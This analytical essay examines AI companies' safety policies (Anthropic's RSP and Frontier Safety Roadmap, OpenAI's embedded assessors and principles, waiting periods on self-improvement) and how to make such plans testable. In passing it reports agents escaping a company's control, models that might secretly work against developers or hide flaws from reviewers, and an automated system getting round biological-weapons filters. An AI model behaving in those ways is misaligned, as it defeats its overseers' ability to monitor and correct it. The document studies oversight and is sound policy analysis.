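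Lakatos held that a revised theory should predict something new, and Karnofsky's does. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects some companies to do good safety work because their staff believe in it, and others to match the visible parts. If so, other companies should start publishing Risk Reports and roadmaps as good as Anthropic's. He set no date, so nobody can yet say the prediction has failed.

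### Whether rivals followed because of Anthropic

OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after the RSP, which is long for Anthropic's "a few months". Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

These dates fit the race to the top, but they also fit two other explanations. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, to develop the idea and persuade companies to adopt it, so the other companies may have got the idea from METR, and Anthropic may only have been the first to act on it. Governments were also pressing companies to publish such policies. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the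 Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

| | Anthropic's example | METR's advice | Government summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rivals start drafting soon after September 2023 | Rivals were already talking to METR before then | Frameworks appear just before a summit or deadline |
| Content | Rivals copy features found only in Anthropic's policy | Rivals include advice from METR that Anthropic left out | Frameworks cover what governments asked for and little more |
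| Stated reasons | Internal messages mention recruits or customers lost to Anthropic | Drafts credit METR's advice | Staff describe the framework as keeping a promise to governments |

The timing suggests that most companies were responding to the summits rather than copying Anthropic. OpenAI's case fits either explanation, because it announced that it was working on a similar policy about five weeks after the RSP appeared and about a week before the Bletchley summit. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit opened. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon waited until February 2025, when the deadline fell. A company that was only copying Anthropic would have had no reason to wait seventeen months and then publish in the month of a summit.

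The content of the policies does little to show which explanation is right. OpenAI graded dangers from Low to Critical, and Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels", so neither copied Anthropic's ASLs. All three companies used the if-then structure, but METR was recommending it to everyone.

The summits might also be a link in Anthropic's chain instead of a rival to it:

Anthropic's policy → governments ask for similar policies → other companies write them

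Anthropic had hoped for something like this when it wrote that policies such as its own might become industry standards and inform laws. It deserves credit for the frameworks that companies wrote to meet the Seoul promise if officials took the idea for the promise from the RSP, but much less if they took it from METR or already had it. The officials' drafts and correspondence could show where the idea came from.

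The stated reasons are the best place to look for Anthropic's influence, because Amodei has described how the pressure reaches other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

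This is a plausible mechanism, and the companies that lost the recruits could confirm or deny it. But Amodei is judging the effect of his own requests, and he may remember the successes best. Anthropic could test the mechanism by listing several practices that no rival has adopted and asking recruits to mention a randomly chosen half. If the mechanism is as strong as he thinks, rivals should adopt more of those practices than of the others over the following year.

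Amodei also makes a larger claim, that a company run in this way can make AI less risky than it would be if the company did not exist:

net reduction in risk = risk avoided because rivals improve − risk added because the whole field speeds up

He writes that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. Even a perfect count of the frameworks that rivals copied could not settle whether he is right, because it would measure only part of the upward pull and none of the acceleration.

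### Whether the example can also lower standards

If rivals copy Anthropic's stricter practices, they may copy its looser ones too. Williams and Freund worry about this because many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP. Other companies could cite the new version as a reason to weaken their own promises, especially about pausing, without adding any transparency.

Companies had already been writing exceptions for several years. Anthropic widened its own in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its safeguards might depend on whether other developers did the same, and it described some of them as recommendations for the whole industry. Two months later, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic also recast its stricter safeguards as industry-wide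 recommendations.

This sequence looks like imitation, some of it by Anthropic, but the companies could also have been responding separately to the same commercial pressure. Still, anyone who credits Anthropic with its rivals' frameworks because they came later and look similar should, by the same reasoning, hold it partly responsible for their exceptions.

Anthropic tried to guard against a race to the bottom with three promises about competitors. If it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their safety or delay until it can. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic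 will make a significant effort to copy it, though not necessarily by delaying.

The first two promises leave a large gap. Suppose four rivals are close behind, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being able to show that its model is safe. The chance that all four can is only 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. In the other 59 per cent of cases, Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one rival has no strong safety argument, so neither promise to delay applies. The AI Futures Project already put the leading American companies at most two months apart, so this may be the normal situation.

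Williams and Freund welcome the promise to copy better safeguards because it supports a race to the top. The promise could also provide direct evidence of such a race if Anthropic named each safeguard it had adopted from a rival under it and gave the date of adoption.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause shows that a leading company can stop briefly by itself, but it is much weaker evidence against Karnofsky's argument, since he was worried about stopping for years. OpenAI had also just lost control of its own agents, which is a stronger reason to stop than any rival's policy.

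### The pledge of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. He committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same.

Altman's pledge, made in answer to Anthropic's and on the same day, is the best evidence so far that a rival responded to Anthropic's example. If OpenAI had been going to announce such a plan that autumn anyway, with each of 90 days equally likely, the chance of it choosing the same day by coincidence would be about 1 per cent.

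But a promise made on the same day shows only that Anthropic influenced the promise. OpenAI had already begun letting evaluators in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI after the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack might have led to a lasting arrangement even if Amodei had not written his essay.

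OpenAI soon began to set terms for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for them, and that one principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors publish. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

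Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will search the largest training run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

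| | What an employee can usually do | What OpenAI's assessors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to staff | Speak to any colleague | Speak to people OpenAI has approved, and involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Read internal material | Use the code, tools and messages that bear on the work | Use selected code, data and models, without the company's internal messaging |
| Choose what to study | Follow a problem wherever it leads, subject to a manager | Work within an agreed scope, which for METR's alignment assessment is one training run |
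| Publish findings | Publish only with the company's permission | Publish reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details |

The terms differ between assessors. The rule about unapproved staff comes from Apollo's agreement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She considers interviews essential because staff can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October, which called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

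The assessors have more freedom to publish than an employee does. Apollo says that OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from a conversation, though, it must prove it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally before publishing. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

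Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that an independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what the investigators see. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Caution is reasonable after OpenAI's recent serious security failures, but Altman made his pledge after them, so they cannot explain why the terms are narrower than he promised.

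OpenAI's stated reason for the agreements also differs from the reason for the pledge. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord is a rival explanation for the agreements, but Amodei's proposals may have influenced the accord itself, since he writes that it advocated similar steps. California's lawsuit came in November, too late to have caused the pledge, but it may have given OpenAI a further reason to make an announcement.

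So OpenAI matched the general idea. Outsiders can study unreleased models on its premises and publish what they find, which goes well beyond testing a model shortly before its launch. But it did not match employee-like access, the demanding part. Karnofsky's revised account would predict this, because he expects companies to match what people can see. Recruits and journalists notice whether a company has embedded evaluators, but few will ask whether those evaluators can read its internal messages. If a race to the top works through reputation, companies will therefore tend to adopt the name of a practice more widely than its terms.

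A fair judgement also depends on knowing Anthropic's own terms. Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work at his company. If they can talk to anyone and read what an employee can, OpenAI fell short of its rival as well as its own promise. If Anthropic's terms turn out to be as narrow as OpenAI's, OpenAI matched Anthropic, and both fell short of their promises. Mowshowitz hopes that the pilot will lead to the full pledge. Apollo's four months end in the spring of 2027, and the next agreements will show whether it does.

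### OpenAI's principles of 30 November

On November 30, 2026, two weeks after signing the agreements, OpenAI proposed standards that every developer would share. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, contains two principles. The first is that there should be adjustable limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people. The second is that a developer should show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each new capability threshold.

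The second principle is an if-then commitment much like those in the 2023 RSP. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that OpenAI wants all developers to follow it so that careful ones do not lose out. This is close to the argument Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to act alone. The similarity could mean that Anthropic persuaded its rival, but both companies had also learned the disadvantages of slowing down while others continue.

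OpenAI also suggested a way to make thresholds less ambiguous. It would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th word of a passage before seeing it, and the passage has *N* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gives every correct word a 10 per cent chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers usually calculate it over fragments of words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and says it will publish its own figures over time.

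If companies all measured a number like this on the same text, they could agree on whether a model has crossed a line. They would still have to agree on where to draw the line, and a low perplexity does not show whether a model can escape from a test environment or help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's difficulty with biology would therefore remain, as a dispute over which figure is dangerous. OpenAI proposes to judge the first threshold mainly by whether people can still monitor the model, which outside assessors could test directly if they had enough access.

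## How to write an AI plan so that evidence can count against it

On the day OpenAI published its principles, Amodei asked Congress to make AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and said that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. Numbers and dates help, but a company can include both in a plan that no evidence could count against.

### The parts of a testable plan

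Another of Anthropic's announcements that day had this weakness. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." The statement has an actor, an action and a date. But Tech Trenches' hostile blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. The company could therefore start training in January or in June and still have kept its word.

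A testable plan has ten parts. The table fills them in for Anthropic's hope that other developers will publish their own safety goals. Anthropic expresses this hope in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of safety goals that its policy has required since February 2026. The figures in the table are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic |
| Action | It publishes dated safety goals and grades itself on them |
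| Links and mechanisms | Recruits compare companies → rivals fear losing them → rivals publish goals too |
| Observable for each link | Recruits mention the goals when they turn down a rival; the rival's managers discuss this; the rival's goals appear |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Threshold | Two of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published and graded such goals |
| Probability | 40 per cent, against 25 per cent if Anthropic had published nothing |
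| Main rival explanation | A new law requires companies to publish goals |
| Judge | A research group that none of these companies pays |
| If a link fails | Anthropic stops citing the Roadmap as part of a race to the top |

Other people can use the probability to grade the author. The usual measure for a single forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40 per cent that rivals will publish goals scores 0.36 if they do and 0.16 if they don't. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but the average over twenty forecasts shows whether she does better than she would by always forecasting 50 per cent, which scores 0.25 every time.

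The last row matters because a company can admit that a link has failed and carry on as before. If it decides beforehand what it will do, outsiders can see whether it did.

### Assumption-based planning

Planners also have to find the conditions their plan depends on. In 1993 James Dewar and three colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a method for this called assumption-based planning. They developed it for the US Army, which had planned for decades around a Soviet threat that had just disappeared. The American export controls on AI chips can illustrate the method's five steps.

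1. **Find the load-bearing assumptions.** An assumption is load-bearing if planners would have to change the plan significantly should it turn out false. The export controls assume that Chinese companies cannot get enough advanced chips elsewhere.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** Planners ask what could plausibly make each assumption false during the life of the plan. Huawei might learn to make comparable chips in large numbers.
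3. **Choose signposts.** A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that shows an assumption is failing. A Chinese company might train a leading model entirely on Chinese chips.
4. **Take shaping actions.** These help to keep the assumption true. Washington has pressed the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machines, to restrict their own sales.
5. **Take hedging actions.** These prepare for the assumption to fail. The government could pay for better defences against cyberattack, which would be useful even if China caught up.

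The list also helps with Duhem's problem, which is that a failed prediction does not show which belief to give up. If the export controls fail and no signpost has appeared, their supporters will find it hard to blame an assumption, so the failure counts mainly against the strategy. If a signpost appears, officials have a reason to act before they know whether the controls have worked.

With Dewar's method, planners can list only the assumptions they notice, so they do better if a critic helps with the list. The method also doesn't require anyone to estimate what would happen without the plan.

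### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster can supply that estimate by giving two probabilities, P(outcome | action) and P(outcome | no action). The difference between them can be a badly misleading measure of the action's effect when somebody chooses the action for a reason.

Suppose a company sometimes delays a model, and a fifth of its models alarm its testers.

| | Alarming model | Ordinary model |
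|---|---|---|
| Share of models | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the company delays it | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a serious incident after a delay | 20% | 3% |
| Chance of a serious incident without a delay | 30% | 4% |

Delay reduces the danger for both kinds of model. But the company mostly delays the alarming ones, so

P(incident | delay) = (0.16 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.03) / 0.24 ≈ 0.14

P(incident | no delay) = (0.04 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.04) / 0.76 ≈ 0.05

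Both forecasts are accurate, and a reader who took the difference as the effect of delay would conclude that delays nearly triple the risk.

One remedy is to ask separately about each kind of model. In this example that gives the right answer, which for an alarming model is 20 against 30 per cent. But it works only if the forecaster knows what the company reacts to, and companies know things about their models that forecasters don't. The other remedy is to decide at random, as the Bocconi researchers did when they assigned founders to classes. A company would not decide at random whether to release a dangerous model, but it could make smaller decisions that way, such as which of its teams gets a new model first.

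People could make the same mistake about waiting periods. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei's proposal would let a qualified agency extend the wait. If the agency extends it for the models that look worst, those models may well cause more trouble afterwards than the rest, and opponents could use the record to argue that waiting does harm.

### What Amodei proposed

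Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and each generation arrives faster than the one before. He doesn't think today's models can do this without people, but says they may soon. He compares a waiting period to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

Häggström (2026) quotes the terms of Anthropic's trial in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety is exempt. Amodei calls the trial an experiment and has said Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

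The argument makes a chain:

waiting period → the newest model stays out of capability research → progress slows and people study the model → they fix serious problems before it helps build its successor → less chance of losing control

The best evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic comes from METR, which spent 12 August to 29 October inside the company. According to Tech Trenches's summary, METR found that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

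But the rule removes only the newest model, and researchers keep using the one before it. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* − *w*/*r* days

because the work done during the wait would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new model. If the new model is 25 per cent faster, a 60-day wait costs 12 days for each generation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the idea through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which also allows for the way delays build up. A 60-day wait put off superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

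In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two". If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, one extra year would take a wait of about 174 days (365 / 126 × 60), far longer than he proposed. Gould and Bostock's estimate is only as reliable as the forecasting model's assumptions about how much each new AI speeds up research. Their reason for expecting a small effect, that the older AI is nearly as good, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

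A short wait could still be worthwhile if people use it to examine the new model. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a model from immediately working on its successor. This is true by definition, so it cannot show that the delay is long enough. METR's visit lasted eleven weeks, which suggests that outsiders can't learn much in 14 days, although METR was studying a whole company's research instead of a single model. felipecalerof adds in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that time spent at a dangerous stage without useful work can increase risk, for example by giving thieves longer to steal a model.

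The plan's aims also conflict. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That lead is long enough for a delay of 126 days but not for one of two years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei could answer that careful work makes the risk small in less time, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The size of the slowdown the plan needs depends on whether Lifland or Amodei is right.

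### The same plan with failure conditions

Anthropic could turn its trial into a test of the larger proposal. The thresholds and probabilities in this version are again only examples, and Anthropic would have to choose its own before the next model is ready.

| Link | What to observe | It fails if | Chance it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model stays out of capability research | A log of every internal use, which METR reads | METR finds a clear breach or cannot see the log | 85% | Anthropic publishes the breach and starts the wait again |
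| This slows research | Half the research teams, chosen by lot, wait 60 days and the rest wait 14 | The teams that wait longer are less than 10 per cent slower on matched tasks | 50% | Anthropic asks Congress for a different limit, such as one on computing power |
| People find serious problems in time | Reviewers search a copy of the model for ten flaws that another team has planted | They find fewer than eight by day 14 | 25% | The next wait lasts as long as the reviewers needed to find eight |
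| Staff fix the problems | A list of serious problems still open on the last day | The model starts capability research with one still open | 60% | Anthropic withdraws the model from that research until staff fix the problem |
| Rivals wait too | A law or signed agreement that covers the leading American developers | There is neither by the end of 2027 | 30% | Anthropic stops describing the trial as a first step towards an industry limit |

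The planted flaws test the study period without waiting for a real disaster. Anthropic has some experience of making flawed models, because its researchers already deliberately misalign models to check its safety assessments. If reviewers found three of the ten flaws by day 14 and nine by day 60, that would be a good argument for Amodei's longer wait. If they found nine by day 10, he would have to defend the extra weeks on other grounds.

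Research might slow because Anthropic moved staff to security work during its training delay. Assigning teams to the two groups by lot deals with this main rival explanation, since the move should then affect both groups about equally. The comparison is imperfect because teams share ideas. It also covers only one generation, while the danger Amodei describes builds up over several.

METR would be a reasonable judge. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has embedded three groups, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with "employee-like access". METR would need the right to publish its verdict even if Anthropic redacts the details. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether Anthropic keeps its 14-day rule because, according to Tech Trenches, Amodei does not say that anyone will check compliance or log which jobs use the model.

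The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed. To test whether a law slows AI overall, forecasters could choose a level and estimate, before the law passes, when a model will reach it with and without a 60-day wait. Reaching that level later than forecast without the wait would be some evidence that the law worked, unless the forecasters had expected AI to improve too fast.

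The load-bearing assumption about China needs a signpost too, such as a Chinese model coming within three months of the best American one on an index chosen in advance. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends developing technology that lets distrustful governments verify an agreement. This would serve as a shaping action, because it would make a joint slowdown more feasible. The paper also recommends helping society withstand disruptions from AI, which would serve as a hedging action in case a slowdown failed. One of its criteria is that a measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.

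### Anthropic's grades for itself

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest thing to a graded plan that Anthropic has published. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of each goal the company has closed or changed. Anthropic set the five goals below in February and had closed all of them by December 2026.

| Goal | Due in 2026 unless stated | Stated confidence | Anthropic's verdict |
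|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | High | Completed on 29 March |
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April | High | Completed by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July | None given | Completed by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, which describes how its models should behave | 1 October | Moderate to high | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
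| Find ways round its biological-weapons filters better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed on 6 October |

The last of these was the most testable because it set a standard of comparison. Anthropic ran an automated system against three generations of its filters, using eight questions it had also given to outside testers. The system beat the best human answer in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. Anthropic judged the result itself, but outsiders could in principle repeat the comparison.

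Other verdicts depend more on the company's judgement. One of the security projects was to simulate working under extreme security, with physical controls to match. In May Anthropic moved the deadline for the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more urgent improvements. In October it said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project, but admitted that it had not focused on the physical controls. An outside judge might have marked this as partly met.

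The retired goal included a check on a sample of training data. Anthropic stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. This may be because the existing reviews are good or because the check was too weak to find anything. Planting a few bad examples in the data would have helped show which.

Even when Anthropic meets a goal, that shows only that it carried out an action, not that the action made anyone safer. The Roadmap does rest on a causal claim, that public goals act as a forcing function. But after finishing the data report, Anthropic declined to set a new dated goal for the follow-up project because it thought other internal processes would be enough to drive it. If it was right, public goals are not always necessary. A fair test would compare how often Anthropic finishes safety projects on time with and without a public deadline.

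The dates also let readers see a weakness they would have missed in a vaguer document. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal is not due until 1 July 2027. If the early forecast is right, AI could reach that point before the company finishes its security improvements.

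Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that these are public goals, not commitments, and that Anthropic promises a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. He is right that Anthropic decides, but it keeps the old wording of its goals, so anyone can compare that wording with the verdict, as the example of the physical controls shows.

### Objections to written tests

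Researchers can't test a plan to prevent a catastrophe by waiting for the catastrophe, so they can check only the earlier links in its causal chain and must rely on theory for the last one. For example, reviewers who find planted flaws may still miss flaws that a model deliberately hides. An author should therefore state less confidence in the last link than in the tested ones. But a failure at an early link can be enough to show that the plan has failed. If Anthropic's research teams use the new model on day three, the plan has failed, however sound the theory about control may be.

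Companies can also game published thresholds. Anthropic's wait starts only after training ends, so a company under a similar law might start using a nearly finished model before the wait begins. It might also claim that a model does not advance the frontier, or relabel capability research as safety research. Anthropic found its own capability thresholds ambiguous, and similar ambiguity would make such claims hard to disprove. Examiners handle the same problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. A regulator could likewise publish the standard, keep the specific tests secret and inspect logs without notice.

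Vagueness can also hold a coalition together. One member of Congress might vote for a waiting period because she fears losing control of AI, and another because he wants to slow the loss of jobs. A bill that stated only one purpose might lose one of their votes. They could agree on the action, on what companies must report, and on a date when the law expires unless Congress renews it. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons worked like this. Congress limited it to ten years and ordered a study of its effects. Researchers found it hard to detect any clear effect on gun violence. The expiry date still forced Congress to decide, and it let the ban lapse in 2004.

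Some plans have to stay secret. Anthropic redacts parts of its Roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and shares the full version with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company can protect a secret plan against later rewriting by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Changing even one letter would change the code, so when the company reveals the plan, anyone can check that it is the original. Since a company could prepare several plans and reveal only the one that succeeded, it should also give the document to an outside body that knows there is only one.

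Rigid tests can lock in mistakes. A government with a strict stopping rule might abandon a good policy after an unlucky year. Planners should be free to revise a plan, but they should record the date and reason for each change, and a judge should still grade the original prediction.

A rule can also specify how it will change. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies regulation in an economic model where people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. In the model, an adaptive cap on how fast the technology can grow gives the best worst-case guarantee. Among the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator won't later have a reason to abandon it. Amodei's waiting period limits how soon a company can use a new model, but not how much more capable that model can be than the last one. Congress could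 turn it into a cap on growth by making the wait longer for bigger jumps in capability, but it would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate.
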